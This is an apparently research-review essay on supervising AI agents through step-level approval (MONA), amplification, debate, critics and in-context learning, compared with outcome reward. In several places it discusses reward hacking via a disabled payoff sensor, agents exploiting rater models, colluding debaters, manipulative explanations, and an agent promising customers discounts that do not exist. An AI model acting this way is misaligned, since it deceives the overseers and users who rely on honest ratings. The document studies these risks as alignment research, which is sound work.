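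People can supply the end-point scores instead. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played scored positions by features that human experts had designed, weighted partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning. Combined with search, these scores were enough for superhuman chess. AlphaZero examined far fewer positions per second than Stockfish (80,000 against 70 million), but its better judgement of end points made up for the smaller search, and it lost none of their 100 games.

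Search does not remove errors in those judgements. In a task without chance or discounting, search scores a step by adding the rewards along each continuation to the estimated value at its end, and taking the highest total. If every estimate is within ε of the true value, the step's score is also within ε, however far ahead the search looks. This guarantee therefore improves only if later positions are easier to judge than the present one, as they often are in chess. Stockfish uses its basic scores only in quiet positions, with no captures or checks pending, and extends the search until it reaches one.

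A wide search is also likely to find end points that the rater overrates. If the rater's errors are random with a typical size of 0.02, the highest estimate among 1,000 equally good end points will be about 0.065 too high. The search will likewise favor end points that the rater systematically overrates.

Outside games, a rater may have no adequate model to search. A rater scoring an email to a customer, for example, has no rules that determine the customer's reply. Even when there is a model, a search that scores continuations by measured payoff will recommend the hack if "odd" disables the payoff sensor and the model includes that sensor.

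### Splitting the question into parts

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, a method for training AI systems on tasks with no external measure of success. A person divides a hard question into easier ones, gives these to copies of the system being trained, and combines their answers. The system learns to produce the combined answer directly, so it can help with slightly harder questions in the next round.

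At first the system answers at random, so the person does all the useful work. The system learns to copy the person's simple answers, which the person can then use to build better ones. At every stage, the person working with several copies of the system should be "modestly smarter" than one copy alone. To save the person's time, a second model learns to imitate how they choose subquestions and combine answers, and it produces most of the training data.

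Christiano and colleagues describe amplification as very similar to expert iteration, except that the search in expert iteration has an external goal, such as winning, while the goal in amplification is implicit in how the person divides questions and weighs the answers.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" tests iterated amplification on five artificial problems. One is to find where an item ends up after a fixed rearrangement of 64 items is repeated many times. The system can split a question about 40 repetitions into two questions about 20: where the item is after the first 20, and where an item starting there would be after another 20. It keeps splitting questions this way until each involves a single rearrangement, which it can look up. Amplification solved all five problems with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on correct answers. It used about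 twice as much computation per question, but needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to split a problem, whereas training on correct answers needed tens of millions of them.

A program split the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether people can divide real tasks well. Errors accumulated from one level to the next even though the basic lookups always returned the right answer. If answers for 20 repetitions are right 98% of the time, an answer built from two of them will be right only about 96% of the time.

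One real task that Christiano and colleagues consider is comparing two designs for a public transport system. Developers could train a model on how such systems turned out, but each new result would take ten years. An assisted rater could instead ask copies of the model about construction costs, likely delays, the needs of different passengers and possible risks. Splitting the question this way can be inefficient, as long as it helps the rater judge somewhat better than one copy of the model would.

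The same approach could help the rater in the two-step task. They could ask what the agent can do after "odd" and what reward each option gives, then score "odd" at 10 once they learn about "follow-up". This works only if the rater asks about the second state and an assistant has information about the rewards there or can find it.

### When the value lies in the combination

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) applied decomposition to a task that people find slow to judge. They trained GPT-3-family models to summarise novels averaging more than 100,000 words. A program divides a book into short passages. The model summarises each passage, then summarises groups of those summaries, and continues until it has one summary of the whole book. At each stage it also receives earlier summaries as context.

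People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, judging them only against the text the model had received for that stage, so they didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting data on whole books without decomposition would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

The reinforcement learning was myopic because each summarising task was its own episode and no reward passed from one part of the tree to another. The model therefore got no reward for writing a summary of chapter 1 that improved the final summary, except to the extent that raters valued the same qualities in both.

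Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated summaries of it. The best model received 6 out of 7 for more than 5% of its summaries and 5 out of 7 for more than 15%. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones on average and often read like lists of events. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries from any single stage, because mistakes from every stage reached the final summary. Training on the whole tree did no better than training on only the first group of passages and the summary that combined them.

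Dividing the book caused some of the failures. In *Pride and Prejudice*, a character asks for another's hand in a dance, but the model saw too little of the chapter and reported a marriage proposal. A detail in a mystery novel may become important only hundreds of pages later, and a growing love or resentment may appear in many small details, none of which seems worth including in a chapter summary. A rater who sees only one chapter may reasonably prefer a summary that omits such details, and that summary isn't corrected when they turn out to matter.

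Plans can have the same structure. Suppose one assistant judges the action "odd" by its immediate payoff and another judges "follow-up" as a first action. The first assistant reports a payoff of 0, and the second reports that "follow-up" isn't available yet. Both are correct, but the rater can't tell from their answers that the two actions together are worth 10. The rater could ask what "odd" makes possible, but a longer plan may have far too many combinations to ask about. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model might learn better ways to divide a task than their fixed program uses, but they doubt that this would solve every case.

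### Critics that look for mistakes

AI critics are an easier form of help to test, because a person can compare their own judgement with and without one. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find errors in code written by another model. For most of the training, a contractor added a subtle bug to the code, described it, and then ranked several critiques of the altered code. Because the contractor knew what was wrong, they could tell whether a critique had found it. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it to train CriticGPT with reinforcement learning.

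CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than the human reviewers, who typically reported five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones in more than 80% of comparisons on code with inserted bugs, and in 63% on model-written code with naturally occurring errors. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, mostly in tasks that didn't involve code.

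CriticGPT sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, which could mislead a reviewer. People who edited its critiques found about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that better human reviewers surely exist.

Planting errors is a useful way to train a critic without waiting for outcomes, and a developer could do the same with plans by rewarding a critic for finding the planted flaws. But people can plant only flaws they understand. CriticGPT found errors outside code, which suggests that a critic's skill can extend beyond its training examples, but this doesn't show how well it would recognise a flaw that no trainer could have thought of.

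### Two debaters or one adviser

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI debaters can help a judge who knows less than they do. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story without access to the story. Two copies of a language model that had read it each argued for a different answer over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program confirmed which quotations were genuine.

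In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single model that argued for one answer. That answer was wrong in half the cases. The table gives the share of questions that judges answered correctly.

| Help given to the judge | Human judges | Language-model judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One adviser (consultancy) | 78% | 54% |
| Two opposing debaters | 88% | 76% |

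Human judges' accuracy with debate is close to the 89% that people achieved in earlier work when they could read the story. Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 arguments and choosing the one a separate model scored as most likely to convince the judge. When the judges were language models, their decisions became more accurate with more persuasive debaters but less accurate with more persuasive single advisers. Debate improved accuracy because the added persuasiveness helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side.

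An agent trained with MONA that explains its own step to a rater is in the same position as the single adviser, and training rewards it for being persuasive. The result suggests that such explanations could make ratings worse as the agent improves, unless another model has an incentive to point out flaws in the explanations.

However, the debaters' only advantage was that they had read the story. Khan and colleagues note that stronger models may surpass their supervisors in other ways. A judge who can follow an argument about a story once they have the facts might still fail to follow one that depends on a difficult plan.

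Both experiments also concern answers to questions or finished pieces of work. A reviewer can run the code when a critic reports a bug, and debaters can quote the story they disagree about. But the evidence on whether an early experiment will help a research project may not exist yet, and the answer depends partly on what the agent does next. Neither experiment asked people to score a step in an unfinished plan, so their accuracy figures do not measure how accurate assisted step approval would be.

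### A debate over every step

One participant in the discussion under the MONA blog post by Farquhar and colleagues proposed using debate for exactly this purpose. The proposal concerns models that write out long chains of reasoning, and it would work as follows:

1. A person receives a problem, an intended solution, the model's reasoning so far and two possible next steps.
2. Two AI debaters argue over which step is better until the person is convinced.
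3. A judge model learns to imitate the person's choices, and the debaters learn to convince the judge.
4. An approval model learns from the judge's scores and supplies the rewards for MONA.

People would still make some of the choices as the models improved. A debater might point out that a seemingly insightful step only repeats a sentence from 50,000 tokens earlier, or argue that an incorrect step still brings the model closer to the answer. The person would have to value understandable reasoning as well as progress, and would score a correct leap they couldn't follow below a longer series of steps that each made sense.

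The participant thought that people helped by AI debaters would be hard to fool as long as the models were not superhuman and the reasoning was shorter than about a million tokens. Beyond those limits, a person might become too confused for their choices to mean anything. The participant also argued that fooling someone about one step is harder than fooling them about the result of a task that takes weeks.

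The proposal depends on the person starting with an intended solution, much like the labellers who knew the correct answers in the mathematics experiments. If nobody had devised a plan yet, the debaters would have to establish where the plan was going as well as whether the next step would help. If the debaters and the judge are copies of the agent, as the participant suggested, they might also cooperate to deceive the person.

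A further problem is that debate can require a lot of computation. Another participant imagined training a computer-using agent on a trillion small actions of about ten tokens each, with a 10,000-token debate about every action, or 1,000 tokens of debate for each token of action. Rohin Shah replied that developers should use much larger steps, perhaps containing 100 such actions, which would reduce the ratio to ten to one if the debates stayed the same length. He also thought that an ordinary human or language-model overseer would be enough for a weak agent, without any debate.

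The time people spend reviewing is harder to reduce. If a careful review of one step took 50 minutes, as the code reviews did, reviewing a run of 100 steps would take more than 80 hours. Developers can train a model to imitate the reviewers, as both amplification and the debate proposal do, but the agent may then learn to exploit that model's errors.

### Staying ahead of the agent

In an exchange with Richard Ngo about myopic training, Shah argued that amplification and debate do not require a person to judge an agent far more capable than they are. The rater is the person together with their AI help, and the agent can become superhuman as long as this combination remains more capable than the agent. In a debate, for example, the judge and one debater together oversee the other debater.

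Shah argues that the agent is useful even if the rater is more capable, because the agent is much faster. Expert iteration divides the work in the same way, since the search takes far longer than the network to choose a move. The agent can also find a strategy that the rater would have needed more time to find.

Shah accepted that the argument does not apply to an agent more capable than its assisted rater. Developers would then have to hope that the agent generalised well from the ratings, and he did not expect myopic training to make this much more likely than ordinary RL would.

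*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) estimates how quickly oversight deteriorates when the overseer is weaker than the system it oversees. It relates general capability, measured by Elo rating, to performance in four games between the two. It also analyses nested oversight, in which trusted models oversee a stronger model, which then becomes a trusted overseer for the next one. When the overseer is 400 general Elo points weaker, the estimated success rate is 51.7% in a debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in a game about hidden backdoors in code and 9.4% in a wargame. These rates fall further when the overseen systems are stronger.

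Shah wants the assisted rater to be stronger than the agent, so the figures don't refute him, but they do show how much depends on that. If the help falls behind the agent, the rater may fail in most cases. A chain of small steps is also fragile, because if each of five rounds had an independent 90% chance of success, all five would succeed only about 59% of the time.

The games also differ widely, so a rater who stays ahead in one kind of task may not do so in another. Step approval depends on the ability to predict what a step will lead to. AlphaZero's search gets this foresight from exact rules and past results, while a language model gets it from what people have written, often after seeing how similar plans turned out. If developers have also trained the model with outcome reward, its advice will reflect those outcomes too.

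This does not necessarily undo MONA's protection, because an agent cannot influence results that were known before its episode began and so gains nothing by trying to make them look better. But past results may be little help in judging an unfamiliar plan. Ngo expected debates about which action to take to work much better if the judge could refer to what happened later, but allowing that would bring back the agent's incentive to influence those events.

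A helper may also have information that the rater does not receive. Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates a task cannot fully check whether the other party serves their interests. A prediction market can raise the score of a hack without revealing that it is a hack, and an AI adviser could do the same. Debate reduces this risk if an opponent detects the hack and is rewarded for exposing it.

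Training the rater on results could remove its protection against advice it does not understand. In the discussion of MONA, one participant proposed that a weaker, trusted model make the decisions while a stronger model learned to give advice the weaker one liked. The stronger model would then gain nothing by suggesting ideas the weaker one could not understand. Another participant replied that if developers also trained the weaker model to succeed at the task, it would learn to accept any advice that worked, even advice it did not understand.

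## Observations within an episode in place of outcome reward

Even a well-assisted rater has to judge a step before anyone knows how the task will end. But the agent sees what each action does before it chooses the next one, so it can adjust its plan as it discovers things that neither it nor the rater knew at the start.

### Two routes from a result to the agent

A result can change what an agent does in two ways. The agent may observe it, for example as an error message, and take it into account in its next step. Or a developer may turn it into a reward, which training uses to adjust the agent's weights, the numbers in its network that determine how it behaves. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) write a language model's policy as π_θ(· | c), where θ is the weights and c is the context, the text the model is currently working from.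 An observation can influence later behaviour by changing c, and a reward can do so through training that changes θ.

With step approval, a result can't change the score of the step that caused it, but it can still affect later steps. A step in MONA ends with each response from the environment, so the agent can react to every result in its next step. The rater also knows the result when scoring that next step. For example, a step that leads to an error message keeps its score, but both agent and rater can tell from the message that the next step should be different.

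### Approving a test without knowing the answer

Suppose a machine has two settings, A and B, only one of which works. The rater thinks there is a 70% chance that it is A. The agent gets a reward of 10 for committing to the right setting and nothing for committing to the wrong one, and the choice is final. The agent can test A first, for a penalty of 1.

Committing to A without testing is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, and committing to B is worth 3. An agent that tests A keeps it if the test succeeds and switches to B if the test fails, so it always ends up with the right setting. Testing is therefore worth 10 − 1 = 9. A rater who works this out scores the test at 9, above either commitment, so a myopic learner learns to test. If the test fails, the rater scores B at 10 and A at 0.

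The agent therefore chooses B in 30% of episodes, although the rater would have named A at the start. The agent received no reward for the test based on the final choice. It had learned a rule for using the test result, and the result determined which option it chose.

When there are more possibilities, the agent can find answers the rater had almost no chance of guessing. Suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of a program introduced a bug. A rater guessing which one would be right about once in a thousand tries. The agent can find it in ten tests by repeatedly testing the middle version and ruling out half of the remaining candidates. The rater only has to understand why halving the range makes sense.

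The agent also gains nothing by rigging the test. A test that A always passed would provide no information, so a rater who noticed the rigging would score it at 7 − 1 = 6. If the rater didn't notice, the score would be 9, the same as for an honest test, so training would give the agent no reason to prefer the rigged one.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave language models a very similar problem in *Calibrate-Then-Act*. One of several boxes contains a prize, and the agent can commit to a box or check one first. Each check multiplies the final reward by a discount γ. With two boxes and a γ of 0.9, a check reduces the reward by a tenth, so the agent should commit without checking only if it is more than 90% sure, which is also the threshold for the machine.

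One experiment tested Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 100 problems with three boxes. When the prompt left out the probabilities, on which the recommended policy depends, the model followed that policy in 23% of cases. When the prompt stated them, it did so in 94% of cases, or 20% if it could not reason before acting. So the model could already judge whether a test was worth making if it knew the probabilities and could reason first. Developers often use outcome reward on checkable problems to teach models to reason, as DeepSeek did with R1, and an agent may bring that skill to a task where it receives only step approval.

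In a second task, the agent had to read a data file in an unknown format, and the file's name gave a hint about the format. The agent could test one feature of the format, such as the character separating the columns, or run its code. Each action reduced the final reward. Ding and colleagues trained one agent with RL on the discounted final reward, and it always tested before running any code, even when running the code would have reduced the reward less. Another agent, trained on the same reward but also given estimated probabilities for each format, adapted to the size of these reductions. Its average reward was 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the first agent. The gain is small, and the probabilities came through the prompt rather than from a rater. But the first agent did not learn from outcome reward alone when a test was worthwhile, and a rater who knew the probabilities might have taught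 it.

### When the rater's judgement still limits the agent

An overconfident rater can stop the agent from testing. A rater who gives A a 95% chance will score committing at 9.5 and testing at 9. If the true chance is 70%, the agent will earn 7 on average instead of the 9 it could have earned by testing. The rater might notice that A fails more often than expected, but only by using the outcomes of earlier episodes.

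The rater also has to understand what a result implies. When A fails, B must be the answer, but a failed test in a real task may just mean the test is unreliable. If the test of A gives the right answer only 80% of the time, following it is worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7, no more than committing to A at once. Sometimes a result also means little to a rater who lacks the right idea. In the two-step task, a rater gains nothing from reaching the second state if they look at "follow-up" there and still see no use in it.

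A trial also has to use few resources and be reversible. The test of A is worth at most 3, the difference between 10 and 7. If trying A damaged the machine so that B no longer worked, the agent would be committed to A and would also have spent resources on the test. An agent can try a change on a copy of a program, but it can't unsend an email or rerun ten years of a transport policy. A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues suggested that an overseer might look at the result of an action and undo it if it was a mistake. Where this is possible, the action can serve as a test instead of a commitment.

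### Showing the rater the next state

To prevent careless errors, Shah would let the overseer see the page a click leads to before scoring the click. This gives the overseer slightly more information than MONA's rules allow, because the page is an observed consequence of the click.

The agent therefore gains by influencing what the page shows. Shah did not explain why he considered this safe, but his reason was presumably that one click can change little before the rater looks. The argument would be weaker for an action that could run a long program.

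The next state can also correct a rater's estimate. Suppose committing to A immediately shows whether it works, and the rater then gives it a 10 if it works and a 0 if it doesn't. The scores will average 7 if A works 70% of the time and 4 if it works only 40% of the time, however confident the rater was beforehand.

Many results take longer to arrive. In Ngo's example of an agent that sends an email, a supervisor using ordinary RL can give the email a reward of 0 and reward the reply instead, but a rater giving step approval has to score the email straight away. Shah's suggestion doesn't help here, because the next state only shows that the email was sent.

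The agent can still use the reply when it comes. If the customer complains about the email's tone, the agent can apologise, and the rater can consider the complaint when scoring the apology. But the complaint doesn't lower the original email's score, so training doesn't discourage the agent from using the same tone with the next customer. That changes only if the rater remembers the complaint and gives similar emails lower scores in future.

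A longer step lets the rater see more before scoring:

| What the rater sees | Wrong click | Test of setting A | Email to a customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The action only | Has to spot the mistake | Has to value the test in advance | Has to predict the reply |
| The next state as well | Sees the wrong page | Sees whether A passed | Sees that the email has gone |
| Everything in a long step | Sees whether the booking succeeded | Sees whether the final choice worked | Sees the reply |

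If one step includes both the test and the final choice, a rater who saw no point in testing can still teach the agent to test. The rater would score the whole step by its result, and steps with a test would average 9, compared with 7 for steps without one. But the agent would also learn to get friendly replies by promising customers discounts that don't exist, if the rater failed to check. Farquhar and colleagues regard the choice of step size as closely related to the choice of optimisation horizon, and they advise developers to use the largest step they can evaluate accurately. For an email, that step may be too short to include the reply.

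### Learning from consequences without a reward

Observed results can change an agent's weights even if nobody turns them into a reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, started with expert demonstrations of tasks such as buying a product on a website. At each state the expert had visited, a language model proposed several other actions, tried them and recorded what happened. Nobody scored the results, which might be a new page or an error message after an invalid date.

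The researchers used these records in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the state each action would lead to, and then to copy the expert. In the second, the model compared the results of the expert's action and an alternative, and explained why the expert's action was better. It then learned to produce both the explanation and the expert's action.

Both methods did better than plain imitation of the expert in all 24 combinations of three models and eight environments. The table shows success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, except for SearchQA, where it shows a score for the overlap between answers.

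| Environment | Imitation | Predicting results | Explaining results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 80.5 | 85.9 | 85.2 |
| ScienceWorld (simulated experiments) | 54.7 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| TravelPlanner (itineraries) | 17.2 | 25.0 | 32.2 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 16.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Tau-Bench (tool use) | 35.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| SearchQA (web search) | 41.0 | 44.3 | 41.8 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 47.3 | 58.6 | 58.2 |
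| WebArena-Lite (websites) | 4.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The observed results seem to account for much of the gain. When the model instead wrote reasons for the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, its success rate on WebShop fell from 47.3% to 25.0%. Training it to prefer the expert's actions to the alternatives, without showing it the results of either, raised the rate to 53.1%, but that training soon became unstable. The records also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. On WebShop, using them with an eighth of the demonstrations beat imitation of the full set.

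The model learned what its actions did, but the expert still determined which actions were good. The prompt for the explanations was written on the assumption that the expert had chosen better. If the expert in the two-step task always played "safe", the model might try "odd", see the second state and explain why "safe" was the right choice. Zhang and colleagues ran into a mild version of this problem. When the model compared many alternatives in each state, some of them also led to success, and the explanations became less useful.

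The models then received further training with outcome reward in three environments. Success rates rose again, and the models that had learned from their own actions usually stayed ahead of those that had only imitated the expert. Learning from observed consequences therefore gave the agents a better start but did not make reward unnecessary. A rater could take the expert's place and give high scores to alternatives the expert had overlooked, but the experiments did not include a rater.

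### Trial and error in context

An agent that fails may be able to try again with its failure still in context. Language models used to be poor at this. Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RLEF*, noted that leading models did less well by running and revising a program than by writing several programs independently. They used RL to teach models to use the results of running their code.

*Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested the same skill in games and online shopping. Qwen3-4B, a small language model, had up to three attempts at each task. In the paper's method, LaMer, the model writes a reflection after each failure and reads it before the next attempt. Training credits each step with the reward from its own attempt plus a share of the rewards from later ones. The share was 0.6 for the next attempt and 0.6² = 0.36 for the one after.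 A first attempt that fails but reveals something useful can therefore still earn credit.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved within one attempt and within three. Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes.

| Agent | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no reflection | 6.8 → 12.9 | 4.5 → 8.6 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| Prompted, with reflection | 6.4 → 12.1 | 5.5 → 9.8 | 2.7 → 3.5 |
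| Best ordinary RL | 41.6 → 44.1 | 52.0 → 55.1 | 73.4 → 75.2 |
| LaMer | 42.4 → 55.9 | 44.1 → 74.4 | 67.8 → 89.1 |

Before training, reflecting on failures helped barely more than retrying without reflection. Ordinary RL greatly improved the first attempt but taught the agent little about using the next two. LaMer's agent solved fewer MineSweeper and Webshop tasks than the ordinary RL agent on the first attempt but far more by the third, which suggests that it had learned to explore.

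At test time this agent adapts through its context, without changing its weights. But it learned to do this from outcome reward propagated back across whole attempts, which is the opposite of myopic optimisation. Under step approval, a rater would have to recognise that a failed attempt had been informative and score its steps accordingly.

Developers might be able to teach an agent trial and error in one setting and have it use the skill in another. Jiang and colleagues left two kinds of household task in ALFWorld out of training. LaMer's agent succeeded in 81.0% and 50.2% of attempts at these tasks, compared with 58.1% and 36.0% for an agent trained with ordinary RL. An agent could perhaps learn trial and error in games, where the results are reliable, and then receive only step approval in tasks where they are not. But it would bring a habit of giving up reward now to gain more later.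 MONA removes the incentive to learn such a habit but doesn't necessarily remove one the agent already has.

An agent's context can also include scores. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly received the same task together with its earlier answers and their scores. Its answers improved as the record grew, although its weights stayed the same. An agent trained by step approval might likewise pursue a score that it can see, even if the score is never used to train it. Developers who distrust an outcome measure may therefore have to keep it out of the agent's context as well as its reward.

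### Lessons that last beyond the episode

The agent's observations are lost when an episode ends unless someone records them. If the machine with settings A and B is the same one every time, an agent without a record has to test it again in each episode. It runs 100 tests over 100 episodes, when one would have been enough. A rater who remembers the first test's result can score B at 10 from the second episode on, or the agent can look up the result in a shared record.

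Mirtaheri and colleagues measured how much such a record helps. They gave Qwen3.5-9B a series of related tasks in each of four environments, 109 tasks in total. One environment had problems from a single code repository, and another had faulty queries to a single database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and only these counted towards its score. It could then learn from them before the next task, either by keeping past attempts in its context or by updating its weights with GRPO, a common RL algorithm.

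| How the agent learned | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| No learning | 28.8% |
| GRPO only | 37.0% |
| Past attempts in context only | 49.4% |
| Both | 51.6% |

The context figure is for the best of four ways of choosing which attempts to keep. Keeping past attempts in context helped more than RL did, but RL had little data because three of the environments had only 21 or 22 tasks. In the database environment, which had 44, GRPO alone did slightly better than context alone (33.1% against 32.7%).

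This is not evidence that observations can replace outcomes altogether, because the outcomes reached the agent through its context, which included the environment's feedback on each attempt. The best method also kept only attempts that an automatic grader had marked as successful.

The record saved the agent time looking up facts it already knew, but it also made the agent less likely to check things that differed from task to task. In the database environment, the agent increasingly submitted answers without first running a query. In the final task of one series, none of its 16 attempts ran one, whereas every attempt by the agent without a record did. (All the attempts failed anyway, because the grader required the rows to be in an order that the task had not specified.) Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. A rater could try to do the same by giving low scores to unchecked answers,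 without needing to know whether they were right, but Mirtaheri and colleagues did not test this.

The drawback of a shared record for step approval is that it gradually brings outcomes back into the ratings, as the records of earlier agents do in the two-step task. The risk depends partly on what the record contains. A rater can understand and check the claim that setting A fails on this machine, but has to take it on trust that a certain plan earned 10.

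Useful lessons may often fit into the first kind of entry. When Jiang and colleagues varied the information their agent kept between attempts, written reflections alone worked better than full records of the attempts, with success rates of 56.4% against 34.8% on Sokoban and 80.5% against 69.5% on MineSweeper. A rater could read such reflections before relying on them. But the agent was trained to write them with a reward for success in the next attempt, which did not specifically favor reflections that were accurate or easy for a person to follow.

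## The argument that superhuman plans require outcome reward

Explanations, assistants and tests can all help a rater recognise better plans. Some researchers still argue that plans far beyond human ability require reward from actual results. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some superhuman plans contain steps that no available rater would score well beforehand.
2. Explanations, assistance and observations made during the task do not change this.
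3. Outcome reward can reinforce those steps.
4. No other training signal can.

Silver and Sutton (2025) give a strong version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They use the term "human prejudgement" for cases where an expert rates an agent's action, such as health advice or a proposed experiment, without seeing its consequences. They write that such ratings usually put an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent, because it cannot discover better strategies that the rater underappreciates.

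Silver and Sutton argue that developers need grounded rewards, which come from the agent's environment, to go far beyond existing knowledge. A language tutor could learn from its student's exam results, and a health assistant from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. People's reports can also be grounded rewards. Someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, and Silver and Sutton expect this to train a better assistant than an expert who judges the recipe. They object to human judgement only when it comes before the outcome.

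Richard Ngo challenged Rohin Shah to find a way to supervise a Go AI to a superhuman level that avoided the problems of ordinary reward without benefiting greatly from looking at actual consequences. He thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the advantages of each move in advance. He also considered the alternative of rewarding good ways of thinking without working out what they would lead to, but he expected this to be very hard.

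In response, Shah proposed keeping the rater ahead of the agent through amplification or debate. Nobody has yet met the challenge in Go with either method. The chess network that reached grandmaster level when trained on ratings alone doesn't meet it either, because its rater used the exact rules to simulate consequences.

### What a rater can appreciate

Silver and Sutton also write that agents trained on human judgement cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. This is much stronger than claiming that an agent cannot learn strategies its rater underappreciates. A mathematician can recognize a correct proof of an open problem, even though nobody knew the proof before.

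Their main example outside games is AlphaProof, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. AlphaProof shows that reward from a reliable checker can take an agent well beyond human demonstrations. But judging a finished proof requires no forecast. If developers counted writing the whole proof as one step, a rater with the same checker would give the proof the same score.

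In his report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes producing a plan from checking one. He thinks people overlook this difference when they make the related inference that if a task needs long-term planning and humans can't do it themselves, it must need a superhuman AI that pursues long-term goals. He imagines someone who wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI proposes a plan and then suggests next steps as circumstances change. It cares only about the reward for each suggestion and isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise good next steps, the AI's best strategy may be to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion dollars.

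The example assumes that the person can recognise good steps, so it leaves open whether some plans contain steps that nobody would recognise as good. Carlsmith accepts that some tasks may be too hard for people even to check, but he argues that people can still check some long tasks that they couldn't do themselves. He also expects that AIs without long-term goals could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, such as finding bugs and running short experiments.

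Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is more pessimistic. His 2023 essay *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”* describes a method in which the AI thinks for a while without access to the outside world, then proposes a step, such as sending an email. People judge some of these proposals before anyone carries them out. One of MONA's developers later confirmed that this is the same idea as MONA.

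The AI's thinking can last for hours and need not make sense to anyone. Byrnes expects this kind of training to encourage the AI to plan ahead and invent its own strategies, since both lead to better proposals. The AI can therefore have ideas that no human would have had, as long as the proposal looks good to the people who judge it. He also expects its explanations to become more elaborate and eventually manipulative, or false where people can't check them. This supports the premise that explanations may not help with the hardest plans.

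Byrnes thinks the loss of capability would be very large and "potentially infinite", so such an AI might be unable to do anything significant. This is a forecast, not an experimental result. It assumes that future AI will learn much as a human brain does over a lifetime, and Byrnes warns that it might not apply to AI based on language models.

### What outcome reward cannot teach

The argument also assumes that outcome reward would succeed where step approval fails. Outcome reward can't reinforce a step the agent never tries. Suppose a plan needs five unusual steps and the agent tries each of them once in every 100 opportunities. It will complete the plan about once in ten billion episodes. A fast simulator might run that many, but a company could not. If a rater could recognise two of the five steps and train the agent to take them every time, the agent would complete the plan about once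 in a million episodes. Jia and colleagues found that learning from totals need not be much harder than learning from step-level rewards, but this doesn't remove the problem, because their result assumes that the data already cover the relevant actions.

Outcomes also give little information when successes are rare. If an ordinary plan succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a better one succeeds twice, it takes about 23,000 attempts with each plan to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Someone who understands why the second plan is better might not need to try either one.

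Some results take too long to arrive to be used as reward. Ought, a research organisation that has argued for supervising an AI's reasoning instead of its results, lists long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research among the tasks for which developers have no outcomes to train on. Ngo expected most training with outcome reward to take place in simulation, where episodes are easy to run. He thought that once an agent was working in the real world, developers could reward it for what it had done a week or a month earlier. But he conceded that for plans lasting years or decades, feedback would have to include predictions under any method.

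Shah also concluded from this that someone has to predict an action's long-term effects, since nobody can wait 100 years to score it. If the agent makes the prediction, Shah argued, people have to trust that it selects actions by what they consider good.

Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding an early sign of success, but choosing that sign also takes foresight. A health assistant rewarded for lowering its user's resting heart rate will improve the user's health only if the developers were right about what a lower heart rate means. If they were wrong, it will learn to lower the heart rate instead of improving the user's health. Outcome reward still has an advantage, because judging one measure in advance is usually easier than judging every step.

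Silver and Sutton suggest correcting such mistakes with a reward function that combines signals from the environment and adapts to users' feedback. If people became concerned about an agent maximising paperclip production, the reward could change before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment. The approach also works only if people notice the problem in time.

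### Learning from outcomes without rewarding them

The argument is weakest in its claim that no other signal could reinforce these steps. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on human thought 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events in terms of spirits, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. Silver and Sutton argue that without contact with the real world, an agent will become an "echo chamber" of existing human knowledge.

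This is a good reason to think that raters who never learn from results will repeat their mistakes. But the scientists in these examples used results as evidence, which changed their beliefs and helped them judge the next plan better. Raters could learn from results in the same way, without any agent receiving a reward for the results of its own actions.

Silver and Sutton describe a world model that learns from experience to predict the results of actions. A health assistant might use one to predict how a user's sleep would change if it recommended a gym or a podcast. In their proposal the agent plans with the model, but developers could also give the model to the rater to help predict outcomes.

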